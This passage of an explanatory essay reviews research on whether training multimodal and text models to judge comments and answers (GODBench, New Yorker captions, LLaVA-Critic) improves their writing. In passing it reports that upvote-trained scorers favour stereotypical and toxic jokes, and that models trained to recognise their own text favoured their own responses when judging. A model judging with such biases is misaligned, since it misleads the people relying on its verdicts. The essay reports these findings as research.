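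Fine-tuning can teach a model the taste of one audience. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Software chooses which captions to show raters, so a caption's rank should depend less on luck than a comment's like count does.

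They made 5,580 pairs of captions, 20 for each of 279 cartoons. In half of the pairs, one caption came from the top ten and the other from around rank 1,000. The other half were harder, with one caption from ranks 30 to 39 and the other from ranks 300 to 309. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the higher-ranked caption. The model received a written description of the cartoon instead of the image, along with explanations that o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote for both captions.

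The test used 100 other cartoons. Five well-known experts, including cartoonists and editors, also judged 50 pairs of each kind while viewing the cartoons. Accuracy is in percent.

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Average expert | 78.0 | 61.6 |
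| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

The fine-tuned model did better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best one, Bob Mankoff, who created the contest. (A table caption in the paper puts the model ahead of the best expert, but the figures and the main text both put it behind.) The experts judged so few pairs that the result is best treated as a tie. The true gain from fine-tuning may also be well below 15 points. On a subset of 200 test pairs, GPT-4o reached 71.5% to 76.5% on the easier kind with similar prompting and no fine-tuning.

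Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked knowledge of this audience's preferences. Their expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, so understanding why captions were funny was no longer the main obstacle. Asking GPT-4o to imagine being a particular kind of reader, such as a lawyer in her fifties who grew up with the magazine, added at most three points, while training on the readers' actual ratings added much more.

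The experts' answers are also a rough check on whether the crowd's ranking reflects more than the crowd's own taste. On the easier pairs, two experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, and an average expert agreed with the crowd 78% of the time, so the crowd predicted an expert's choice about as well as another expert did. On the harder pairs, where the captions were closer in rank, the figures were 68% and 62%, so the crowd's preferences there seem to reflect its own taste more.

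This is good evidence that a model can learn from ratings to judge as an audience does. Zhou and colleagues never had the fine-tuned model write captions, so the result isn't evidence about writing. They acknowledge that choosing between two captions may not capture the challenges of producing one, and leave using their model to generate humour for future work.

### When popular comments are worse

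On a news site, the best comment may get few likes. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness, and Interest* (2024) uses raters' judgments as labels instead of like counts. Between three and ten raters read each training comment and say whether it is constructive, meaning that it makes specific or well-reasoned points without being disrespectful or provocative. The label is the fraction of raters who say yes. Putting the highest-scoring comments first made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting to readers.

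Wu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies of constructive comments that likes often don't reflect how well reasoned or useful a comment is, and that these qualities need separate models, although their own popularity labels use only likes. The difference hardly matters for the snow video, where viewers aren't looking for well-reasoned comments, but it would matter a great deal if someone used a judge trained on joke comments to sort replies in a mental-health forum.

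Jokes may also get more likes for being nasty. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, October 2025) had six open models complete 10,000 jokes, five times each. The setups were neutral but came from Reddit jokes that relied on stereotypes. A scoring model trained on Reddit upvotes then rated the completions. Among the top-scoring completions for each setup, average humour scores were up to 7% higher for jokes with stereotypes and about 6% higher for toxic ones. For individual models, the increases reached 10% and 20% respectively.

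Dogra and colleagues also had a language model rate the jokes. It rated 80.9% of the strongly stereotypical ones as hilarious, compared with 68.7% of those without stereotypes. Overall, humour correlated weakly with stereotypes (0.10) and toxicity (0.21).

The evidence that people share this preference is weaker, and comes from their ratings of satirical headlines written by language models. Among GPT-4's headlines, 20.5% of the funny ones contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of the unfunny ones. Those percentages match 8 out of 39 and 5 out of 55, so the difference could easily be chance. The toxicity figures are harder to interpret, because the detector also classed more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

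Still, the upvote-trained scorer's result is the worrying one for a model that learns from likes. Dogra and colleagues suggest that the scorer's bias might come from the Reddit community's tastes. If so, the scorer learned its task correctly, and any model trained to agree with it would pick up the same preference.

### Why likes are still useful

Likes are a better label than all this might suggest. Kuaishou presumably wants to know which comments its viewers will like, so popularity is the target itself, and a model that predicts it from length and format serves that purpose. But the same score is poor evidence that the model will write better comments, because a model can learn how long good jokes tend to be without learning to write one.

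The moderators' review of GOD-level comments should also keep out some that are popular but offensive or empty. However, moderators who start from the most-liked comments can only reject comments, not add brilliant ones that nobody saw. The moderators also had no part in separating high-quality comments from ordinary ones or in ordering the comments for the ranking task.

There is direct evidence that votes reflect quality. Sakabe and colleagues asked new raters to judge how funny Oogiri answers were, using the answers with the most votes, an average number of votes and the fewest votes for 200 prompts. The average ratings were 2.56, 1.91 and 1.23 out of 4, which put the top answers about one standard deviation above the middle ones and two above the bottom ones. In an experiment on public Facebook pages, *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) found that ordering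 comments by readers' feedback instead of by date raised the predicted quality of the comments people saw from 0.2 to 0.45.

A model can also learn good taste from unreliable labels if the errors are random. Suppose chance reverses the label on a fifth of all pairs, regardless of the comments' content. The better comment is still labelled better 80% of the time, so training pushes the model towards giving it a probability of 0.8. A model that has learned this picks the better comment every time, but it would score only 80% on test labels with the same error rate, so its judging score would understate how good its taste was.

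More data doesn't help if the errors follow a pattern. If short or cruel comments get extra likes regardless of merit, each new example strengthens the model's preference for them, and its test score rises as a result. Nobody appears to have run the controls that would show how much this happens on GODBench. The fine-tuned models clearly got better at predicting what Kuaishou's viewers like, and they probably got somewhat better at recognising wit, but the published scores can't show how much of the gain that explains.

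## Why better judging can leave writing unchanged

Even if training on GODBench taught the two models to recognise wit, and not just the length and format that tend to go with likes, their comments might not improve. Judging exercises don't ensure that the models will use this ability when writing, or that the training won't make their writing worse.

### What the loss contains

For a selection question, the loss is

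L = −log P(letter | video, comments, "choose the best comment")

and for the snow video the letter is B. The quality of the model's own comments depends on a different quantity,

P(comment | video, "write a comment")

which never appears in L. In principle, training could bring L close to zero and leave every probability in the second expression where it was.

In practice those probabilities will move, because the same weights compute both. A gradient step changes the weights in the direction that makes the right letter more likely. If the step has size η, the log-probability of any written comment changes by approximately

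η × ∇log P(letter | …) · ∇log P(comment | …)

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to every trainable weight, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the two tasks rely on different weights, this number is close to zero and the writing hardly changes. A positive number makes the comment more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Nothing in L controls the sign.

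Even a positive number for the stomach joke wouldn't be enough to improve the writing. The probabilities of all possible comments add up to one, so the writing improves only if probability moves from bad comments to good ones. Training might, for example, make the model more sensitive to what the man is eating. That could raise the probability of the joke "Stomach: What is this thing I'm eating?" and the flat remark "Isn't it that he can't cook?" by the same factor, so jokes would be no more common relative to flat remarks.

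### The rule a coherent model would follow

If a model's judging and writing came from one consistent set of beliefs, they would obey Bayes' rule:

P(comment | video, good) ∝ P(good | video, comment) × P(comment | video)

The left side is the probability of writing a comment when the instruction asks for a good one. On the right are the judge's score, meaning the probability that the comment is good, and the probability of writing the comment when any comment will do. Here is the calculation for a model that can write only the three comments on the snow video:

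| Comment | Writing probability | Judge's score | Product | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Isn't it that he can't cook?" | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.37 |
| C: "Toilet at night: No, buddy, stop!" | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.39 |
| B: "Stomach: What is this thing I'm eating?" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.19, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. If the scores are accurate, the chance that a comment is good rises from 0.19 to 0.37.

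In such a model, better judging would improve writing automatically. Suppose the judge could barely tell the comments apart before fine-tuning and scored them 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The same calculation would then give the stomach joke a probability of only 0.06, and the true chance of a good comment would be 0.21. Sharpening the scores to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 would raise that chance to 0.37 without any training on writing. Anyone who infers better comments from better judging scores implicitly assumes that the model works something like this.

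However, the rule only multiplies each comment's probability by its score divided by the average score, which is a factor of 4.7 for the stomach joke. If the model had started with a one-in-a-million chance of writing that joke, the chance would rise to only 4.7 in a million. So even a coherent model with excellent taste would almost never write jokes that it was very unlikely to write at the start.

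*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies judges that score a response by how much its probability has risen since training began. It proves that such a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the probability of the right answers grows by no more than a constant factor. In the paper's experiment, the task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The trained models accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones but couldn't generate a single correct route.

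Fine-tuning on judging also doesn't enforce Bayes' rule. The rule relates the model's responses to three instructions (judge this comment, write a comment, write a good comment), but the fine-tuning trains only the first. If training raises the judge's score for the stomach joke from 0.4 to 0.9, the loss doesn't penalize the model for leaving the probability of writing it at 0.06.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derived a similar rule for questions with several right answers. Their idealised agent is unsure which answers are right, but it never gives an answer it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, or an answer it believes is right when asked for a wrong one. They proved that the odds the agent assigns to an answer being right equal a ratio multiplied by a correction factor. The ratio is the probability that the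 agent gives the answer when asked for a right one, divided by the probability that it gives the same answer when asked for a wrong one.

In the snow example, Bayes' rule similarly implies that a coherent writer would be 38 times as likely to produce the stomach joke when asked for a good comment as when asked for a bad one. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that language models are not rational agents of this kind, because they lack consistent beliefs about the answers to a question.

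### The case for shared features

The best argument for transfer assumes only that judging and writing draw on the same internal features, even if the model isn't perfectly coherent. To choose the stomach joke for the right reason, a model has to recognize that the man is calling snow a buffet, that eating it is a bad idea, and that an organ complaining about it is funny. Recognizing these things would also help a model write its own joke. In both tasks, the frames pass through the same image encoder and the same layers. If judging exercises sharpen the model's representation of what is absurd in a video, that representation is also available when the model writes.

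Writing also involves something like judging at every token. To write a funny comment that begins with "Stomach:", the model needs to give a funny continuation a higher probability than an unfunny one. A feature that tracks whether a finished comment is funny may well respond to a half-finished one too.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) provides some support for this outside comedy. Reinforcement learning on checking solutions alone made a model better at solving problems. Checking and solving are probably more closely linked than judging and writing comments, since checking a solution often means working through much of the same problem.

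Better judging can improve comments through features that judging and writing share only if the gain comes from features of the video and the joke. If it comes from a preference for short comments with a colon, the model could at most pick up a habit of writing that way.

The features also have to be active when the model has no comments to read. Part of what a model learns from selection exercises may be how to compare the supplied texts and pick the letter of the strongest one. When the model writes, its input contains no such texts, so it can't use this skill.

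The features also have to affect the choice of words in the right direction. A model can rate a comment with a talking stomach as funny, but may still be unlikely to start a comment with "Stomach" when thousands of other openings are possible.

### How often models disagree with themselves

A model may reject its own answers when it judges them, or endorse answers it would never give. Researchers call this disagreement the generator-validator gap and have measured it since 2023. It would be rare if judging and writing relied entirely on the same processes.

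Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, had a model answer a question and then assess its own answer. In one task, the model rewrites "The economy is bad" to be more humorous, for instance with a joke about burning dollar bills. It then sees the original and the rewrite in random order and picks the funnier one. The model is consistent if it picks its own rewrite, which it would do about 50% of the time by guessing.

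Averaged over several kinds of task, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 79.1% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. GPT-4 reached 94.3% on rewriting for style, but there the model only has to judge a joke to be funnier than a plain statement about the economy, which is much easier than choosing among thirteen well-liked comments.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its answer and its verdict agreed, which raised its consistency from 60% to 93% and improved both its answers and its verdicts. But the training targets included the written answers as well as the verdicts, so the result doesn't show that training on judging alone improves writing.

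A model can pass this test and still misjudge the many answers it would seldom give. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter measure of consistency. It takes many candidate answers and correlates the log-odds that the model would write each one with the log-odds that the model would say yes to it, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. One model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

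For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the correlation was 76.4 for naming the category a thing belongs to and 58.4 for finding synonyms. Some of that agreement comes from distinguishing right answers from obviously wrong ones. The correlations fell to 54.8 and 32.8 among correct answers only. They were lower still on trivia questions (19.4) and on predicting the last word of a passage (6.1). GODBench's harder selection questions are more like these cases, since every option is a comment that people liked.

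In the same study, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways. Training the judge to rank answers as the writer does raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points. Training the writer to follow the judge closed the gap less well, and its effect on Gemma's answers varied widely. Gemma's mean reciprocal rank, which would be 100 if the correct answer were always the most likely one, rose from 19.4 to 43.1 on naming categories but fell from 52.8 to 17.0 on trivia. Training a model to follow its own judgments can therefore make its writing much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the judge's rankings contain too little information to reshape what the model writes.

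Some of the measured disagreement between judging and writing is not incoherence. A good judge would accept both helium and oganesson as examples of noble gases, but nobody would expect a writer to name them equally often. Similarly, the stomach joke in the example above has a judge's score of 0.9 but a coherent writing probability of only 0.24.

Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) corrected for how common each answer is in general by subtracting a measure of it. On following instructions, writing code and naming members of a category, the uncorrected correlations were 16.3, 34.1 and 31.5. The better of two corrections for each task raised them to 44.0, 38.5 and 50.0, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. After they trained the writer to follow the judge with the correction built in, it ranked correct answers higher among the supplied candidates. But they don't show that the answer the model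 actually gives improved.

Models can also be better at writing than at judging, relative to people. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people at both writing answers and choosing them on 13 language datasets. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but trailed them at choosing, and on seven both models did. Asked to pick the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% when the wrong options were easy to rule out and 19% when they were subtly wrong.

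The models were compared with people, so the result doesn't mean that they scored higher at writing than at choosing. Both models are also three years old. Still, the result suggests that a model can write well without judging well. If so, poor judging wasn't holding back its writing, and better judging may not improve that writing much.

Models tend to learn to judge facts before they learn to produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease", each worded ten different ways. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on versions of the facts with changed answers, the models gave the new answers, but when they had to check a proposed answer, they accepted both the new and the old.

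In that experiment, training completely changed what the models wrote but left part of their judging unchanged. For GODBench, the effect would have to run the other way, from judging to writing, so the parallel isn't exact. But the experiment does show that the two abilities can be only loosely connected in the same model.

Much stronger models also have this gap between judging and producing. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about 50% of the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues distinguish such factual gaps from aesthetic ones, like recognising great prose without being able to write it. They didn't test aesthetic gaps, the group that comments fall into.

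### How training on short answers can damage writing

Training a model to judge comments may do nothing for the comments it writes. It can also make them worse, most obviously by teaching it to keep every answer short.

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a text model with 13 billion parameters, to answer only "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". Its summary of an article about the Italian Grand Prix changed from "Hamilton won the British Grand Prix." before fine-tuning to "True" afterwards.

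They call this format specialisation, and found that it begins at the start of training. To separate format from content, they shuffled the labels, so the answers kept their format but no longer matched the questions. At the first step, the shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the real data did. By step 400, the two directions had little in common. So the model learned what an answer looks like before it learned much about which answer is correct. Even a short training run can therefore do damage before it brings the benefit.

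Another experiment is closer to GODBench because its answers were also letters. They fine-tuned the same model on multiple-choice science questions, then tested it on other tasks with one worked example in each prompt. The last column of the table is for a two-stage method they designed to prevent format specialisation.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After two-stage fine-tuning |
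|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 17.58 | 0.05 | 21.10 |
| English to German translation | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.80 |
| News summaries | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.48 |
| Summaries of how-to articles | 4.59 | 0.00 | 5.20 |

(The trivia score is the percentage of exact matches. The others measure overlap with a reference text.)

The first stage of the two-stage method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt captures most of the task's format. The second stage trains the model with the soft prompt in place, and Wang and colleagues then remove the soft prompt for tasks with a different format.

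These results are also some of the better evidence for shared features. The model trained only on letters, yet its summaries scored higher than before once the format no longer interfered. The gain is only about one point, and overlap with a reference summary is a crude measure of quality. But it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model something useful for writing while hiding it.

Mixing writing exercises into the training helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added English-to-French translation to the true-or-false exercises, ordinary fine-tuning left the trivia score at 15.76, close to where it started, but the score for news summaries still fell to 0.44, so practicing translation evidently didn't protect summarizing.

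Milder forms of this damage would be harder to notice. The target in a judging exercise usually includes the token that ends the answer, so training also teaches the model to stop early. A model tuned this way might still comment on the snow video, but only tersely, with something like "Poor stomach." It might also settle into one format, writing every comment as an object's name followed by a colon and a line of speech.

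Training a model to judge can hurt its writing even when it never has to output a short answer. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, built a small network that writes a sentence to fit a given premise and a label, such as "contradiction", for how the two should relate. To classify a pair of sentences, they calculate how likely the network is to write the second sentence under each label, then use Bayes' rule to choose the most probable label. Judging and writing are therefore linked by design, since both use the same network's probabilities.

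In one study, researchers first trained a network to write and then tuned it to classify. The tuning raised accuracy from 79.1% to 82.2% on one dataset and from 61.7% to 62.6% on another, but it also led to ungrammatical or repetitive sentences. Before tuning, when asked to contradict the premise that there is no child holding a water gun, the network wrote "A child is holding a water gun." After tuning, it wrote "There is child child holding a water gun with water."

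A model can get better at judging comments without getting better at writing them because the loss rewards a large ratio between a sentence's probability under the right label and its probability under the wrong ones. Suppose a good sentence starts with a probability of one in a million under the right label and one in ten million under a wrong one, a ratio of 10. If tuning lowers these to one in a billion and one in a trillion, the ratio rises to 1,000. The model then classifies the sentence more confidently but is a thousand times less likely to write it when given the right label.

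Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with a few examples and don't measure how common it is. Their loss also acts directly on the probabilities of sentences, while GODBench's loss acts on letters, so the same mechanism wouldn't apply to GODBench. Their work is still relevant because it shows that a model can become a better judge and a worse writer in the same training run, even when a formula connects judging to writing.

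Forgetting is another risk. After teaching models invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original answers fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models forgot less. Many GOD-level comments depend on memes and cultural references, so a fine-tuned model might still recognise a joke about Thanos but become less likely to produce one, a loss that its judging score would not show.

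Most of this evidence comes from text models. Zhai and colleagues studied forgetting in multimodal models in 2023, but only on image classification, as Wang and colleagues note. The answers in that task are short class labels.

Damage on the scale of mT5's is unlikely in the GODBench models. Wang and colleagues updated every weight in mT5, which had no previous instruction tuning, at a learning rate of 0.001. Lei and colleagues used LoRA at a learning rate 200 times lower, on models already tuned to follow many kinds of instruction. The fine-tuned Qwen2-VL would probably still respond to a request for a comment with a comment rather than the letter B. It is more likely that its comments would become shorter or more formulaic, or not change noticeably.

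## Experiments on whether training to judge improves other abilities

The GODBench experiment did not include writing scores for its fine-tuned models, but other researchers have trained multimodal models to judge and then tested them on different tasks. In the most detailed of these experiments, reinforcement learning on judging data made a model better at answering questions about images, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data made it slightly worse.

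### Rewarding the model for the right verdict

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, the successor to one of the two models in the GODBench experiment, on about 40,000 pairs of answers about images. The pairs came from the dataset that Xiong and colleagues built for LLaVA-Critic. Each example has an image, a question, two answers from different models, and a label that marks the better answer or a tie. People supplied some labels and GPT models the rest.

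In one example from that dataset, the question is what is visible in a picture of a small train in a park. One answer describes a train with six cars, and the other describes one with four red cars. The train has four cars, so the second answer is better.

Wang and colleagues threw away the dataset's written reasons, which came from GPT-4o, because they wanted the model to find its own way of comparing answers instead of copying GPT's. They kept only the labels and used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An attempt consists of some reasoning between two markers, followed by a verdict in a box. The reward is

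r = 0.9 × r_pref + 0.1 × r_format

where r_pref is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and r_format is 1 if the attempt follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict in the right layout therefore earns 1, and a wrong verdict in the right layout earns 0.1.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same example and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the train example, all in the right layout, and five pick the four-car answer. The average reward is 0.66, so the five correct attempts are 0.34 above it and the three wrong ones are 0.56 below. Training then raises the probability of the words in the five correct attempts and lowers the probability of the words in the other three. If all eight attempts had been correct, their rewards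 would all have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from them.

The training targets in the GODBench recipe were apparently just letters and lists. Here, training changes the probability of every word in the model's reasoning about the image, so the model practices writing about what it sees, even though the reward depends only on the verdict and the layout.

### The effect on answering questions

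Wang and colleagues tested the model on 26 benchmarks. The overall average excludes two in which the model operates a computer, because some of the comparison models couldn't do them. Across the other 24, the average rose from 54.28 to 57.38, a gain of 3.1 points. The advertised gain of 5.7% is this increase relative to 54.28. Two of the 24 measure judging itself. Without them, the average rose from 53.4 to 56.4, so the gain in answering questions is about as large as the overall gain.

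They also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same 40,000 pairs. The next table compares the two trained models with the original, both when it answers directly and when it is prompted to reason first. The number of benchmarks in each group is in brackets.

| Benchmarks | Original, answering directly | Original, reasoning first | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
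| Judging (2) | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| General visual question answering (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning (9) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Overall (24) | 54.28 | 54.37 | 53.56 | 57.38 |

Reinforcement learning improved every group. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the overall average by 0.7 points and general visual question answering by 2.6, and it barely changed judging.

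Some reasoning scores rose under supervised fine-tuning. The video average went from 46.3 to 48.4, and the score on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, went from 22.1 to 29.3. However, Wang and colleagues generally prompted their trained models to reason first, and that prompt improves the original model's scores without any training. When the original model is given the same prompt, it matches the supervised model on judging and outperforms it in the other four groups. MathVision is an exception, because the prompt alone raises the original model's score only to 24.3.

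The difference in results could come from the training method, from GPT-4o's written reasons, or from both, because the supervised model also learned to reproduce those reasons, while the other model saw only labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning makes models generalise less well, which fits the evidence on forgetting and format narrowing in text models.

This experiment can't show how supervised fine-tuning affects other abilities when it teaches a model to judge, because this supervised model hardly improved at judging. GODBench's models improved by 20 points or more at choosing the best of three comments, so we can't conclude from this experiment that GODBench's supervised fine-tuning also made them worse at other tasks.

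More supervised data didn't help much. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the full LLaVA-Critic dataset of 113,000 examples, updating different parts of the model in each. Judging averages were between 61.9 and 62.5, and overall averages between 53.96 and 54.35. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised judging averages to between 64.5 and 67.5, but overall averages were still only between 55.4 and 56.1, below the 57.38 from reinforcement learning alone.

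The model trained with reinforcement learning only to judge scored nearly as well as ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same Qwen model but was trained with reinforcement learning on 70,000 questions with known answers. Excluding the two judging benchmarks, the judging model averaged 56.41 and ThinkLite-VL-7B averaged 56.72.

Other starting models gained less. Wang and colleagues repeated the judging training on ThinkLite-VL-7B, two versions of a model called MiMo-VL, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The overall averages of these four models rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. All five starting models improved, but the 3.1-point gain was the largest and is probably not typical.

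### Why judging practice helped

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the gain. The first is that the model learns to perceive images better. It has to count the cars to choose between the two descriptions of the train, and in many other pairs one answer mentions something that isn't in the image. The second explanation is that the model gets into the habit of reasoning before it answers, which the reward for layout encourages.

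To separate the effect of practising the layout from that of learning to judge correctly, the researchers trained another copy of the model with a reward only for the layout, which has the model reason before answering. This copy averaged 54.72 overall, only 0.35 points more than the original model scored when prompted to reason first (54.37). Rewarding correct verdicts as well raised the average to 57.38, so most of the gain came from learning to reach the right verdict.

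The scores on individual groups also fit the perception explanation. After layout training, the score for general visual question answering was 57.4, the same as with the prompt alone, while full training raised it to 60.7. In one example, the model has to use a bar chart to decide whether *Avengers: Infinity War* had the highest North American box office revenue of 2018. The original model reads the film's figure of 678.82 million dollars and wrongly concludes that no film earned more. A version trained to judge finds *Black Panther* at 700.06 million and answers no.

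Better perception could explain the remaining gain, but so could more careful reasoning, because a reward for correct verdicts also favours steps such as checking every bar in the chart before answering. The layout-only model was rewarded only for putting some reasoning between the markers, regardless of its quality. Comparing against this model rules out layout as the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of better perception from that of better reasoning.

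The trained model also became a better judge of its own answers. Wang and colleagues had it answer each question 128 times and then hold a knockout tournament, in which it compared the answers two at a time until one was left. These are the averages on five benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer | 54.9 |
| Most common of 128 answers | 58.3 |
| Knockout judged by the original Qwen model | 59.4 |
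| Knockout judged by the trained model | 64.0 |
| Perfect judge | 93.9 |

Both knockouts use the same 128 answers, so the 4.6-point difference between them comes from better judging and doesn't mean the model's individual answers improved. The perfect judge's score is a less realistic target than it looks, because 128 guesses at a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right option.

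Judging and answering scores rose together for about the first 200 steps of training. The judging score then fluctuated, while the answering score peaked around step 350 and declined. Wang and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence of a direct link between the two abilities. This is weak evidence, because any two scores that improve during the same training run will be correlated, even if they improve for separate reasons. The later decline also means that a developer who used only judging scores to decide when to stop training could end up with a model that had already become worse at answering.

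### When supervised fine-tuning does improve judging

Supervised fine-tuning on the LLaVA-Critic data looks much more effective in another study. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two judges that Xiong and colleagues had trained from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The first scores each answer separately, and the second compares two answers. On the pairs for which a score could be recovered from the first judge's output, the original model was right about 38% of the time. The first judge reached 52.9%, a gain of 14.7 points, and the second reached 47.4%, a gain of 9.2.

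Wang and colleagues also used VL-RewardBench, as one of two judging benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's score on it only from 50.7% to 51.9% with the 40,000 pairs, and to 52.5% at best with all 113,000 examples. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since Xiong and colleagues used the same 113,000 examples.

The starting points are a likelier explanation. LLaVA-OneVision-7B began well below the 50% that random guessing would score on these pairs, partly because of how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. For about three-quarters of its 1,250 pairs, they had four small models judge a large pool and kept the pairs that all four consistently got wrong. One of the four was closely related to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so the benchmark contains many pairs that this kind of model gets wrong.

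A model that starts at 38% can gain 12 points without learning to judge, because random guessing would score 50%. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B started at chance, so it could not improve this way. Both models reached nearly the same score after supervised training, 52.9% and 52.5%, which suggests that supervised training on this data gets a model of this size slightly above chance on these pairs wherever it starts. Reinforcement learning got Qwen to 61.5%.

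The studies differ in other ways, including how they collected verdicts, so the final scores may match partly by coincidence. Still, the 14.7 points are poor evidence that supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the model's judgment. This objection doesn't apply to GODBench, which didn't select for test questions that small models get wrong.

Supervised training on short verdicts can also affect judging tasks that weren't part of the training, and can make a model worse at them. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three language models to recognise text they had written. When asked which of two responses was better, the models then chose their own more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. The study didn't measure whether the models' writing changed.

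### Open-ended answers after training to judge

LLaVA-Critic is the experiment closest to comment writing. Xiong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters for one epoch. They tested these models as judges and also on open-ended chat about images, where a model writes a free-form answer and a grader scores its quality.

Both versions became better judges, especially the smaller one. The correlation between its scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.36 to 0.73, while the larger model's rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Chat performance changed much less. The first five benchmarks in the table are open-ended, and the last two are multiple-choice benchmarks included for comparison.

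| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 67.8 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| WildVision-Bench | 54.0 | 54.5 | 51.7 | 54.8 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | 3.19 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 3.74 |
| MMBench | 80.8 | 79.3 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| MMStar | 61.7 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 64.2 |

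Nine of the ten open-ended scores rose, mostly by small amounts, and all four multiple-choice scores fell. This is some evidence that supervised training on judging can improve a model's writing, or at least not harm it. The opposite happened to the text model that learned to answer every question with "True" or "False". LLaVA-Critic probably avoided this because its training targets included paragraphs of prose.

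Those paragraphs make it hard to credit the gains to judging. GPT-4o wrote them, so the model was trained to imitate a stronger model's descriptions of images. That could improve its own descriptions even if it learned nothing from the verdicts. A fair control would be to train another copy on GPT-4o's prose about the same images without any judging, but Xiong and colleagues report no such run.

The model may also have learned what the graders look for. Xiong and colleagues took the grading instructions in their training data from seven existing benchmarks, including four of the five open-ended ones in the table. The exception is LiveBench, where the smaller model's score fell by 0.9 and the larger model's rose by only 0.4. Two scores are too few to settle the matter, but they are what one would expect if some of the improvement came from familiarity with the grading criteria. (The images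 and questions in the training data didn't come from the benchmarks.)

A model trained on GODBench's letters and lists would have neither advantage.

### Do good judges tend to be good writers?

Another kind of study compares many models to see whether the better judges are also the better writers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, call this relationship generation-evaluation consistency. They rank models by skill at judging other models' responses and compare that ranking with one based on the models' own responses. Testing a new model as a judge could save money because it requires no new ratings of that model's responses.

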